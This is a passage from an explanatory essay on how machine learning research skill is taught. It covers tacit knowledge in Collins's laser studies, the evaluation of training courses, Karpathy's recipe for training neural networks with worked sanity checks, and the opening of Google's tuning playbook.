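# Practitioner playbooks and hands-on curricula for machine learning research: what they teach and what they leave to practice

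## Why research skill is hard to write down, and how to tell whether a guide teaches it

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Most of the best-known systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training a network takes skill, and so does mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Newcomers have usually learned both skills by working with someone who already had them. Several practitioners have also tried to teach them through documents and courses that people can use on their own. Among the best known are a recipe by Andrej Karpathy, playbooks from Google and the AI company Hugging Face, a course of coding exercises called ARENA, and Neel Nanda's interpretability guides. How much people can learn from these materials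 depends on the kind of skill involved.

### What training a network involves

A network takes an input, say the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, say a probability for each of ten animals. The adjustable numbers inside it are its parameters. They start out random, so the first outputs are guesswork. To improve the outputs, the practitioner needs a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong an output is. For sorting pictures into classes, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer. If the picture shows a cat and the network gave "cat" a 50% probability, the loss is 0.69. At 1% it is 4.6, and at 100% it is zero.

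The training program then works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. It moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The *learning rate* sets the size of each step. Computing the gradient over all the data for every step would be slow, so the program uses a small random sample, a *batch*. With 50,000 photographs and batches of 100, one pass through the data takes 500 steps. A larger batch gives a steadier estimate of the gradient but takes more computation per step.

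A network with one parameter, w, and loss w² shows why the learning rate matters. The gradient is 2w, so a step with learning rate r multiplies w by (1 − 2r). With r = 0.1, w shrinks by a fifth at each step and soon gets close to zero, its best value. With r = 0.001, halving w takes about 350 steps. With r = 1.1, each step multiplies w by −1.2, and the loss grows without limit. Nobody has a formula this simple for a real network, where the workable range shifts with the batch size, the network's design and the stage of training, so practitioners find it by trial.

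A large enough network can reach a low loss on the examples used for training (the *training set*) by memorising them, and then do badly on new ones. This is called *overfitting*. To guard against it, practitioners hold back some examples, the *validation set*, which the program never uses to adjust the parameters. If the loss on the training set keeps falling while the loss on the validation set climbs, the network is overfitting. Practitioners also use the validation set to choose *hyperparameters*, which are settings that a person fixes before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the number of layers. They train several networks with different settings and keep the one that does best on the validation set.

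A textbook can teach all of that in a chapter. The difficulty starts when a result is worse than it should be. Suppose a network gets 84% of the validation pictures right and other groups report 93% with the same design. The learning rate may be too low, or some labels may be wrong. The program may also scale the brightness of the validation pictures differently from that of the training pictures. That would be a *silent failure*, a bug that raises no error and only makes the result somewhat worse. Checking each possibility can take another training run, which can last minutes or weeks. The wait between making a choice and finding out whether it was right is the *feedback loop*, and when it is long, guessing well matters a great deal. Experienced people guess better than novices, but often they cannot explain how.

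### Knowledge that people have and do not tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of know-how *tacit knowledge* and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise an acquaintance's face among thousands but cannot explain how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, centres on an ambiguity in Polanyi's slogan. It could mean that nobody has yet put the knowledge into words, or that nobody ever could. The difference matters to anyone writing a guide, because a guide could spell out the first kind of knowledge but not the second.

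In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist of science Harry Collins studied this problem by tracing how physicists learned to build a new device, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length, toured the laboratories, and later interviewed the North American groups from which the technique had come. Nobody could dispute whether a laboratory had succeeded, because its laser either worked or did not.

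Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. There was plenty to read, since about thirteen papers a quarter were citing the original article. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one, and many went back for more help after a first failure. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built a laser.

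Decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the plainest example of what the visitors picked up. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not fire. Someone who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. With the electrodes, the error was unnecessary precision. One source laboratory passed on equations for their shape and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and one laboratory found the job impossible. But another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

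Collins warned that he had chosen a field unusually well suited to his argument, because it was too new for anyone to have absorbed its tricks as a student. More important here, the early articles were written to claim priority, not to instruct, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said openly that a published article never contains enough for someone else to repeat the work. The failure of those papers is therefore weak evidence about a text whose writer is trying to help. Collins did come across one such text, a later article with scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. This was the closest his study came to testing a playbook, but he was writing before the outcome was known.

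In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins later distinguished three kinds of knowledge that he had treated as one in the laser study. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. People can put it into words, at least a bit at a time, and he now thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. The other two kinds are harder to put into words. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Scientists can in principle describe the mechanism, but a description will not keep a beginner upright. Collective tacit knowledge is what a person absorbs by living in a community, such as a baker's sense of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins sees no foreseeable way to make it explicit.

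Playbooks aim to teach the relational kind. For example, an expert could always have written "Check that the program scales both sets of pictures the same way" but perhaps never thought to. *Research taste*, the judgement by which a researcher picks promising questions and predicts which experiments will prove useful, seems more like the baker's sense of a good loaf, at least in part, because a field's members decide together what counts as an interesting result.

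A single experiment can require both knowledge that is easy to write down and knowledge that isn't. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Glasgow group trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating. The Moscow team had reported a quality factor of 400 million, and for about twenty years nobody in the West got much past 50 million. The Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, then hosted a Russian colleague in their own laboratory for a week, and still failed. They passed 100 million in June 1999, after he came back. Some of what they learned from him is now easy to write down, such as using a very short thread to hang the crystal, saving the best vacuum for the final run, and varying the set-up for days before believing a disappointing number. The right amount of grease on the thread is harder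 to write down. Experimenters judged it by eye, and one of them could say only that there was a feel for it.

Based on this case, Collins proposed that scientists report how hard a result was to get, including the number of months and failed attempts before the first success and the number of attempts it takes now. Without that information, a learner who has failed ten times cannot tell whether they are making a mistake or whether that many failures is normal. Machine learning researchers could report this easily, since their programs can log every run.

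Experts also have knowledge they are unaware of. Early builders copied the short lead from working lasers without realising that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that it is odd to call this knowledge, given that nobody knew it. The objection seems right, so even a careful writer cannot teach such a detail, but copying the whole apparatus will reproduce it. Software is far easier to copy than a laser, so a working program can carry good choices that its author never thought to explain. A learner who copies the program gets the result but may not learn why it works.

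### Three forms of guide

*Codification* means turning know-how into something a person can use without meeting its author. In machine learning it has taken three main forms. One is the written procedure, or playbook, which sets out what to do, in what order, and why. The documents from Karpathy, Google and Hugging Face are playbooks. Their weakness, which the laser builders also ran into, is that the writer has to guess which details the reader will get wrong.

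A guided exercise avoids some of this difficulty. The author chooses a problem, writes part of the code, and supplies a test and a solution, as in ARENA, so the learner finds out within seconds whether the missing part works. But the author has already done much of the research by picking a question, knowing that it has an answer, and dividing it into pieces of the right size.

Advice on how to learn, Nanda's speciality, leaves more of the work to the reader. It covers what to read, when to stop reading, and how to choose a first project. It can direct a person towards experience that no text contains, but it can't show whether they learned anything from that experience.

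### Four levels of evidence

Trainers in business have long had to show that their courses do some good, and most of them use a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick set out in 1959. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels*, give its four words as reaction, learning, behaviour and results. Applied to a course on training networks, they come out like this:

| Level | What the evaluator asks | Example |
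|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did learners like it or find it useful? | Participants give the week on language models 9 out of 10. |
| Learning | What do they know or do at the end that they could not before? | Given a training program with five planted bugs, a participant finds four without help. |
| Behaviour | Do they work differently afterwards? | Six months on, a participant's logs show a check of the data before every long run. |
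| Results | Does the work turn out better? | The participant's team reaches the same accuracy with half the computing time. |

Evidence is scarcer for the lower rows of the table. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) cites survey figures from the mid-1990s in which companies measured reactions for over 90% of their courses, learning for about a third, behaviour for about a tenth, and results for almost none. It is tempting to use reactions as a substitute for the other three measures.

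Learners' enjoyment of a course is a poor guide to what they learned or how they will perform. Alliger and colleagues pooled correlations from 34 studies, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Enjoyment correlated 0.02 with a knowledge test straight after the course and 0.07 with later job performance. Ratings of how useful the training would be correlated more strongly, at 0.26 and 0.18, though those two figures rest on only six and three correlations. The knowledge tests themselves correlated only 0.11 with job performance. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees know the workplace they are going back to and can tell whether it will let them use what they learned. A survey that asks "will you use this?" is therefore more informative than one that asks "did you enjoy this?", but a correlation of 0.18 still accounts for only about 3% of the variation in job performance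 between people.

Self-rated confidence, a learner's own score for how well they could do something, is closer to a measure of mood than of learning. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, found that people's ratings of their own knowledge tracked their motivation and satisfaction most closely, and their actual learning only moderately. Practice at self-rating, with feedback, did not eliminate this difference.

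Students can even learn more from the class they think taught them less. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues had introductory physics students at Harvard attend one class where they worked on problems and one where they listened to a lecture. The students scored higher on tests after the problem-solving class but believed they had learned more from the lecture. They seem to have taken the extra effort as a sign that learning was going badly. A frustrating week of debugging could easily teach more than a polished talk and still get a lower rating.

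Learning does not automatically become behaviour either. Grossman (2011) reports that in *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, a meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, effects shrank substantially where researchers compared learning with later behaviour at work. The meta-analysis also found average effects of about 0.6 standard deviations at all four levels, but these averages don't show how much learning carries over, because they come from different sets of studies, with 234 effects for learning and 26 for results.

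Most course evaluations would be far more convincing with a comparison group, which shows how much participants would have improved without the course. People who sign up for a demanding course are keen, so if their test scores double in a month, some of that gain would have come anyway from reading documentation and asking an AI assistant for help. To find out how much, the organiser can draw lots among equally qualified applicants, admit some now and others later, and test everyone before the second group starts. Without the draw, the stronger applicants tend to get the places in the first group.

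In a performance test, someone who does not know who took the course scores learners on a task, such as finding planted bugs, instead of relying on the learners' opinions. The tasks should differ from the course exercises because learners can memorise solutions, just as practitioners keep a validation set because a network can memorise its training examples. Such tests suit debugging better than research taste, because the results of good taste may take months to appear.

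They also need more people than a small course has. A study needs roughly 45 learners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, so an organiser who takes thirty at a time would have to run the experiment over several intakes.

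## Karpathy's recipe for training neural networks (2019)

On 30 June 2018 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, tweeted a short list of the most common mistakes people make in training neural networks. It drew enough interest for a webinar, *Technical Deep Dive into a PyTorch Code Sample*, on testing each item in code. *Common Neural Network Mistakes and Best Practices Notes* (afondiel, 2025) explains all six mistakes. People forget to try overfitting a single batch first, to switch the network between its training and evaluation modes, or to reset the gradients between steps. They feed probabilities to a loss function that expects raw scores, keep a redundant parameter next to a batch normalisation layer, or confuse two commands for rearranging an array.

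On 25 April 2019 Karpathy followed the tweet with a blog post, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. It describes the process he uses to avoid errors or find them quickly, rather than listing more of them.

### Why mistakes stay hidden

Karpathy starts from two observations. The first is that neural network training is a *leaky abstraction*, a programmers' term for a tool that people can seemingly use without understanding how it works, until something goes wrong. He contrasts it with Requests, a library that lets a Python programmer fetch a web page in one line without knowing how internet connections work. Neural network libraries come with thirty-line examples that make training look just as easy. Those examples work on problems that resemble sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. He thinks anyone who tries a different kind of problem without understanding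 the method is likely to fail.

The other observation is that training fails silently. Ordinary code usually stops with an error when a programmer supplies text where a number belongs, but a network with a logical mistake in its training code will usually "train but silently work a bit worse".

His best example is a labelling mistake with mirrored images. Suppose a network has to report whether the cyclist in a road photograph is on the left or the right. To get more training data, the programmer adds mirrored copies, a common form of *data augmentation*, but forgets to swap "left" and "right" in their labels. The network may still do quite well, because it can learn to recognise a mirrored picture, perhaps from backwards lettering, and reverse its answer. The programmer sees a decent result and has no reason to suspect the labels.

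Another example is gradients that suddenly become enormous and throw the parameters far off course. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32b* (2026), a blog post on building a small language model, attributes this to depth, since a network with dozens of layers is bound to have cliffs in its loss. The usual remedy is to clip the gradients, which means capping their overall size. TU Berlin's *Common Debugging Patterns* places the one line of code for this after the program computes the gradients and before it updates the parameters.

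Karpathy describes a programmer who means to clip the gradients but clips the loss instead. If the cap is 5 and the network assigns a probability of 0.1% to the correct label for a photograph, the loss is 6.9 but the program records 5. Slightly different parameters would still give 5, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that photograph. Training therefore ignores the examples with the highest loss.

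Karpathy also mentions a text model that, because of an off-by-one error, receives the word it is supposed to predict as input. In another example, someone starts from a pretrained network but forgets to subtract the average pixel value used in its original training.

Later research on much larger systems supports Karpathy's point that training can fail silently. *TTrace* (2025) deals with training spread over many processors, where a program with a silent bug can produce loss and gradient-size curves much like those of a correct one. Most people monitor a run by watching these curves, so they can miss such a bug for the whole run.

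### The six stages

Karpathy's remedy is to add one small thing at a time. He predicts the result of each addition beforehand, and if the prediction is wrong, he stops to find out why. In the earlier example of a network that lags behind other groups' results, if the builder wrote the data loading, augmentation, a novel design and a learning-rate schedule before the first run, any of them could be at fault. When each part has passed a test as it was added, the newest part is the most likely cause.

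The first step is to look at the data. Before writing any network code, Karpathy spends hours scanning thousands of examples. He then writes small scripts to sort them by type of label, size or anything else he can think of, and looks at the outliers, which almost always lead him to a bug. He has found duplicate examples and corrupted labels this way. Duplicates matter because if an image is in both the training and validation sets, a network can get it right in validation by memorising it. Isola (2024), in *Hacker's guide to DL*, an MIT lecture that builds on the recipe, warns about labels stored as single bytes. A byte holds only the numbers 0 to 255, so class 300 becomes class 44.

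Karpathy also pays attention to how he classifies the images himself. If he can classify one from a small patch, the network may need only local detail, and if he can do it from a thumbnail, he can shrink the images.

**2. Full pipeline with a trivial model.** Karpathy sets up training and evaluation end to end with a model too simple to get wrong, and turns off everything optional, including data augmentation. Most of the recipe's checks come in this step.

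| Check | What should happen | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program twice with the same random seed | Identical results | Leftover randomness that blurs later comparisons |
| Measure the loss before any training | The value that arithmetic predicts | A wrong loss function, a wrong number of outputs, badly scaled inputs |
| Train with every input set to zero | A worse result than with real inputs | Inputs that never reach the network, labels attached to the wrong inputs |
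| Train on a handful of examples | The lowest possible loss | Faults in the loss, the labels or the update step |
| Enlarge the model slightly | A lower training loss | Added layers that have no effect |
| Display the data exactly as it enters the network | Pictures that match their labels | Faulty loading or augmentation, such as the unswapped "left" and "right" |
| Compute the gradient of one example's output | A gradient on that example's input only | Examples that leak into one another |
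| Write a slow, explicit version before the fast one | The same answer from both | Mistakes in rearranging arrays |

Karpathy insists on evaluating the model on the entire test set, not on single batches. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy typically varies by about 3 percentage points by chance on 100 examples, but by only 0.3 on 10,000. He also wants a human score for comparison or, failing that, two sets of labels for the same test data, treating one set as the predictions and the other as the truth.

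**3. Overfit.** He looks for a model large enough to reach a low training loss, leaving performance on new data for later. If no model manages it, something is still broken. His main advice is "Don't be a hero": a beginner should copy the simplest good design from the most closely related paper. He adds new kinds of input one at a time and predicts the gain from each.

He also distrusts learning-rate schedules borrowed from other projects, which cause the bug this stage exposes best. Code for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, might cut the rate tenfold after 30 passes through the data, or about 38 million images. With a dataset of 50,000 images, the same code cuts the rate after 1.5 million, about 25 times sooner, and the network may stop learning long before it should. Karpathy keeps the rate constant and tunes the schedule at the very end.

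**4. Regularise.** *Regularisation* means giving up some accuracy on the training set to gain accuracy on new data. Karpathy lists the methods roughly in order of preference. He puts more real data first, followed by augmentation and starting from an already trained network. Removing unreliable inputs, shrinking the model, and stopping when the validation loss begins to rise are lower on the list. Finally, he checks that the filters in the network's first layer resemble edges. Filters that look like noise suggest a fault that the accuracy figure did not show.

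**5. Tune.** He prefers random hyperparameter settings to a regular grid. Nine runs on a three-by-three grid cover only three learning rates, while nine random runs cover nine. If the second hyperparameter doesn't matter, six of the grid runs are wasted.

**6. Squeeze out the last gains.** Karpathy estimates that averaging the predictions of several networks reliably adds about 2% accuracy. Longer training also helps. He once accidentally left a model training over the winter break and found in January that it had reached state-of-the-art performance.

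### Three checks worked by hand

The easiest checks for a novice are those whose correct result can be calculated in advance. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Before training, the scores should be nearly equal, so with ten classes each gets a probability of about 1/10, and the loss should be about −ln(1/10) = 2.303. A loss of 6.9 would suggest 1,000 outputs instead of ten, because ln(1,000) = 6.9. A loss of 230 would suggest that the program adds up the losses in a batch of 100 instead of averaging them.

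With unequal classes the sum changes. Suppose there are ten negative examples for every positive one. A network that gives each example a 50% chance of being positive starts with a loss of ln(2) = 0.693. Karpathy's advice is to set the *bias* of the last layer, a constant that the layer adds to its score, so that the network starts out predicting the true proportion. The right value is ln(positives/negatives) = ln(1/10) = −2.303, which gives a probability of 1/11, or 0.091. The expected loss is then

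(1/11) × ln(11) + (10/11) × ln(11/10) = 0.218 + 0.087 = 0.305

For a dataset with a 1:10 ratio of positives to negatives, Karpathy recommends setting the output bias so that the network initially predicts a probability of 0.1. The correct figure is 1/11, but the difference adds only about 0.0005 to the loss, too little to notice. Without the adjusted bias, the network uses its first steps to learn that positives are rare, and the loss curve drops steeply and then flattens like a hockey stick. Karpathy also recommends a run with zeroed inputs as a baseline. On this dataset, a network that ignores its input and always answers "negative" scores 91%, so 91% accuracy may mean that the network has learned nothing from its inputs.

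The initial loss check needs some tolerance. *Classification on imbalanced data*, a tutorial for Google's machine learning library TensorFlow, applies Karpathy's advice to 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent. Before adjusting the bias, the tutorial gives an expected loss of 0.693, but its own code prints 1.3086, and the text doesn't explain the difference. The cause is probably the last layer's random weights. They scatter the scores, and confident wrong guesses raise the loss more than confident right ones lower it. For a legitimate transaction, a score of +2 gives a loss of 2.13 and a score of −2 gives 0.13. The average loss is 1.13, although the average score is zero. A learner who expected exactly 0.693 could waste time looking for a bug. Starting the last layer's weights at zero removes the discrepancy. With the bias set to −6.36, the tutorial's loss starts at 0.0121,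 close to the 0.0132 it predicts.

Setting the output layer's bias seems to help the start of training more than the end. *Initializing the Bias in Output Layers*, by cmpatino, tests this on networks that tell frogs from everything else in small pictures. The adjusted bias removed the hockey stick from the loss curve, but a pretrained network reached the same performance by the fifth epoch with either bias. Among networks trained from scratch, those with the ordinary bias were ahead after five epochs, and the two groups were about equal by the end of training. So the main benefits are a loss curve that is easier to read and a chance to catch errors in the first second of a run.

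The dependency test catches bugs that mix data from different examples in a batch. Suppose a batch has three examples, a, b and c, each consisting of two numbers, and the network should return 2 × the first number + 3 × the second for each example. The computer stores the batch in the order a1, a2, b1, b2, c1, c2. To process all three examples at once, the programmer rearranges the numbers into two rows and three columns, with one example in each column. The command *transpose* does this correctly. The command *view* fills the new shape in storage order, giving the rows a1, a2, b1 and b2, c1, c2. The next line of code expects this shape, so no error appears, but the middle column now contains a2 and c1 instead of b1 and b2, and the output for b is 2 × a2 + 3 × c1.

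To find the mistake, the programmer temporarily makes the output for b the loss and computes the gradient for every input.

| | Gradient on a | Gradient on b | Gradient on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| *transpose* | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| *view* | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Only b should have a gradient. The wrong command would ruin the result in this tiny network, but in a large one enough of the right information usually gets through. Karpathy notes that the network learns to ignore the other examples and trains fairly well. He uses the same test on models that predict a sequence, where the output at one position should depend only on earlier positions. There it would catch the off-by-one error.

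Checking which inputs receive a gradient can also reveal a broken connection. *Clogs and Leaks* describes how Python's ordinary square-root function silently turns a PyTorch value into a plain number, which blocks the gradient. An input that affects the output only through such a call gets no gradient, though it should.

Isola suggests an easier precaution, testing the code on made-up data whose dimensions are different prime numbers. Reordering the axes changes the shape of a 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 array but not that of a 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 array.

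When a network is trained on only two examples, such as one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, its loss should fall to zero. A loss that stays higher points to a mistake in the program or its settings, because the test removes the other usual causes. The network doesn't have to cope with new pictures, so a shortage of data can't be the cause. It can memorise a wrong label as easily as a right one. The model isn't too small either, since Karpathy says to enlarge it until it can fit the batch. The exceptions are easy to rule out. For example, two identical pictures with different labels would hold the loss at 0.693.

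This test can fail because of bad settings as well as bad code. In *Sanity check not working*, a learner doing a 2024 course exercise reported that it had failed. The loss should have been near zero after 100 passes, but the last three values were 2.2498, 2.2493 and 2.2488, close to the 2.303 of pure guessing. Such a slow, steady fall suggests that the network was learning in steps that were far too small, or that very little of the gradient was reaching it. The test showed that something was wrong, but the learner still had to find the cause.

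Passing the test proves much less than failing it, so the recipe needs several checks. One mistake listed in the 2018 tweet is giving the loss function probabilities when it expects raw scores, which makes the program apply softmax twice. Before training, the loss is still 2.303, because equal probabilities stay equal. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so the second softmax can never give the right class more than e/(e + 9), or 23%. The loss on a memorised batch therefore cannot fall below 1.46, and the test on a few examples reveals a bug that the starting loss did not. The clipped loss passes both checks, since 2.303 is below the cap of 5 and a memorised batch contains no hard cases. To find that bug, someone would have to sort the training examples by loss and notice that the worst ones never improve.

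### What has lasted and what has aged

The order of the checks is the part of the recipe that has lasted best. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on a testing tool for PyTorch, describes an earlier tool, DeepChecker, that automates much the same sequence. It tests the data and the expected initial loss before training, then whether the network can fit a single batch, and then the behaviour of the full run. *Overfit First* points out that Jeremy Howard, who teaches the fast.ai courses, also put overfitting first in a 2019 lesson. The order makes sense because each check rules out some possible faults before the next one starts, and this is as true for a language model as for the image classifiers Karpathy had in mind.

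Karpathy's most dated advice is his caution about unsupervised pretraining, which means training first on data without human labels. He wrote that it had produced no strong results in modern computer vision, but he made an exception for language, where a model called BERT was doing well. Unsupervised pretraining is now standard. Today's chatbots begin by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and since about 2020 researchers have had strong results with unlabelled pictures as well. His advice that starting from an already trained network rarely hurts still holds, and it was also the firmest conclusion of cmpatino's frog experiment.

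Karpathy suggested smaller batches as a remedy for overfitting. This advice depends on *batch normalisation*, which rescales the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch. A small batch gives a rough estimate of both, and the resulting noise acts as mild regularisation. Isola's lecture covers layer normalisation and RMS normalisation, which most language models use. Both work within a single example, so a smaller batch does not add that noise. Google's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook advises against using the batch size to improve validation results. For pretraining, smaller batches can even be the wrong choice. *Tips & Tricks for Training Neural Networks*, a researcher's list that begins by telling readers to do everything Karpathy says, adds that an image model with 89 million parameters needed batches of at least 1,024 before it improved much.

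Batch normalisation also interferes with the dependency test because it mixes information between examples by design. A correct network that uses it fails the test unless the programmer first switches the network to evaluation mode, in which batch normalisation uses stored averages. Layer normalisation does not have this problem.

The best-known number in the recipe is a learning rate of 3e-4 (0.0003) with Adam, a method for turning gradients into steps. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate whether its gradients are large or small. One learning rate can therefore suit many problems. But the effect of a step depends on the size of the parameter it changes. In a layer 64 units wide, with the usual random start, a typical parameter is about 0.125, and a step of 0.0003 changes it by about a quarter of a percent.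 In a layer 4,096 units wide, a typical parameter is about 0.016, and the same step changes it by about 2%. Karpathy recommended the number only for early baselines. It remains a reasonable first guess for a small network, but his advice doesn't support using it as a default for a large model.

Tuning the schedule last has a similar limit, because it assumes that the practitioner can do another full run. When a model takes weeks to train, the practitioner has to get the schedule right on the first run.

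The test on a few examples is also less conclusive for language models. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it builds on its own output. A loss near zero on a memorised passage therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can write the passage out, so its builder should test that separately.

The recipe's checks also do little to test the software beneath the reader's own program. Another tool, TrainCheck, learns which relationships hold in correct training runs and checks new runs for violations. According to *torchtest2*, it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within a single training step, and most of these were in frameworks, compilers or the code that coordinates many processors. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected compilers, which translate a network into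 fast machine instructions. Someone could follow the recipe perfectly and still get a slightly worse network because of a fault in software they did not write.

### What the recipe names but cannot supply

A beginner can run Karpathy's checks as well as he can when arithmetic gives the expected answer. For other checks, the reader has to know already what to expect. For example, Karpathy watches the network's predictions on the same few examples throughout training. He writes that one can often "feel the network 'struggle'" when the predictions wiggle too much, and that a learning rate that is too high or too low shows in the amount of jitter. But he doesn't say how much is too much, and he probably couldn't. If the prediction for a picture flips between "cat" and "dog" every few steps, the learning rate might be too high, or the picture might just be blurred. People learn to tell the difference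 by watching many runs, including some they know to be faulty, much as the physicists in Collins's study learned how much grease to put on a thread.

The same gap appears throughout the recipe. Karpathy tells readers to check that each new input brings the improvement they would expect, but a novice doesn't know whether to expect half a percentage point or five. He says filters should show "nice edges", which helps only people who have seen some. He thinks patience and attention to detail best predict success, and neither is a form of knowledge. His joke that the best way to search for good settings is to use an intern has some truth in it, because an intern who runs hundreds of experiments acquires the intuition that the post can only describe.

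Part of this could be taught in writing. Karpathy's post has no pictures of prediction histories, but a gallery of twenty, from healthy runs and from runs with known faults, would give beginners something to compare their own with.

### How widely people teach it

University teachers took up the recipe quickly. In *A recipe for training neural networks*, on his laboratory's page, Choe (2021) recommended it as "a really good guideline", though mostly for beginners. Besides Isola's lecture at MIT, it appears in the course notes *Tips for Training Neural Networks* and in lecture slides from the University of Illinois, which quote the advice on Adam in full. Outside universities, Chip Huyen's book on machine learning interviews lists it as reading for the chapter *8.3 Training neural networks*.

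Karpathy's recipe tends to lose detail when others teach it. Czech Technical University's *Training neural networks*, a set of slides on debugging, reduces it to four stages and a checklist, leaving out the predictions that make the steps useful as tests. For example, the checklist includes "Train model with empty inputs" but doesn't mention that the result should be worse than with real inputs. It also includes "Use Adam optimizer" without Karpathy's remark that a well-tuned alternative usually beats Adam on image networks.

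Adoption on this scale shows that experienced teachers find the recipe sound, which is some evidence that it is, but not that students learn from it. In Kirkpatrick's model of training evaluation, adoption belongs at the reaction level, and the reactions are those of teachers. A lecturer can assign the post for years without finding out whether students check their starting loss or find bugs faster.

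Two bloggers have described how they used the recipe. In *How to initialize your bias* (2023), an engineer who predicted arrival times for a delivery platform returned to Karpathy's post when his model began to overfit. He had read it before, but this time he stopped at the line about verifying the initial loss and wondered what it meant. He derived the result himself and extended it to regression, where the best initial bias is the mean of the targets for squared error and the median for absolute error. In his experiment the better bias sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared with longer training. The other blogger, cmpatino, had followed the same advice with good results for some time before testing whether it made any difference. The recipe had evidently changed how both of them worked, but they came to understand why through the extra work they did afterwards. Both were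 already building networks by then, so their accounts show little about what a beginner gets from a first reading.

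## Google's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook (2023)

Karpathy's recipe deals mostly with getting a network to train correctly and covers the choice of settings only briefly. *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023) makes that choice its main subject. Godbole, Dahl and three other researchers and engineers wrote it, and some of them had worked in deep learning since 2006.

They wrote the playbook because they found "an astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" in deep learning and very little written help. Research papers leave out the messy process behind a result to tell a cleaner story, and Collins's laser builders had the same complaint about published articles. Engineers on commercial projects rarely have time to write up what they did, and textbooks stick to principles. The five found tips scattered across blog posts, social media and the appendices of papers. They also saw a wide gap between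 the results of experts and those of less skilled people who seemed to be using the same methods.

Godbole and colleagues add that experts readily admit some of what they do may not be well justified. They therefore present the playbook as their opinions at the time of writing and mark questions that need more research with a robot emoji. More than 25,000 people have starred it on GitHub.

The method starts roughly where Karpathy's first two stages end. It assumes that the data is already clean, the measures of success are sensible, and a program to train and evaluate the network is in place. It also assumes enough computing power to run several trainings at once. The first assumption matters most. If a bug scales the validation photographs differently from the training ones, a hyperparameter search will find the settings that suffer least from the bug, accuracy will rise a little, and the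 practitioner may conclude that the network has reached its limit. The playbook does list some warning signs, such as a training loss that rises during the run or a large share of failed runs, but a reader who has skipped Karpathy's checks could easily spend weeks tuning around a fault.

### One question per round

Godbole and colleagues recommend starting with a model that already works on a similar problem, the most popular optimiser for that kind of problem (an *optimiser* is a method, like Adam, for turning gradients into parameter updates), and a small, fast configuration with no extras. This starting configuration only has to do much better than chance. In each round of tuning after that, the practitioner chooses one narrow goal, runs experiments towards it, learns what they can, and decides whether to adopt the new configuration as the baseline.

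The Deep Learning Tuning Playbook recommends adopting a change only on strong evidence, because a useless addition that happened to be in a lucky run tends to stay in the program and complicate every later experiment. It also recommends spending most of the time on understanding the problem and relatively little on lowering the validation error. Knowing which settings matter, and which can safely stay as they are, reduces the work in later rounds.

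Every hyperparameter has one of three roles in a round of experiments. A *scientific* hyperparameter is one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. The experimenter must tune a *nuisance* hyperparameter separately for each value of the scientific one to compare those values fairly. A *fixed* hyperparameter keeps one value throughout the round, so the conclusion may hold only for that value.

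An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A team wants to know which of two activation functions suits its network. An activation function is the simple operation that each unit applies to its input before passing it on. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The team's current network uses tanh with a learning rate of 0.01. These are the made-up validation errors, in percent:

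| Learning rate | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| 0.003 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 0.03 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | training fails | 8.2 |

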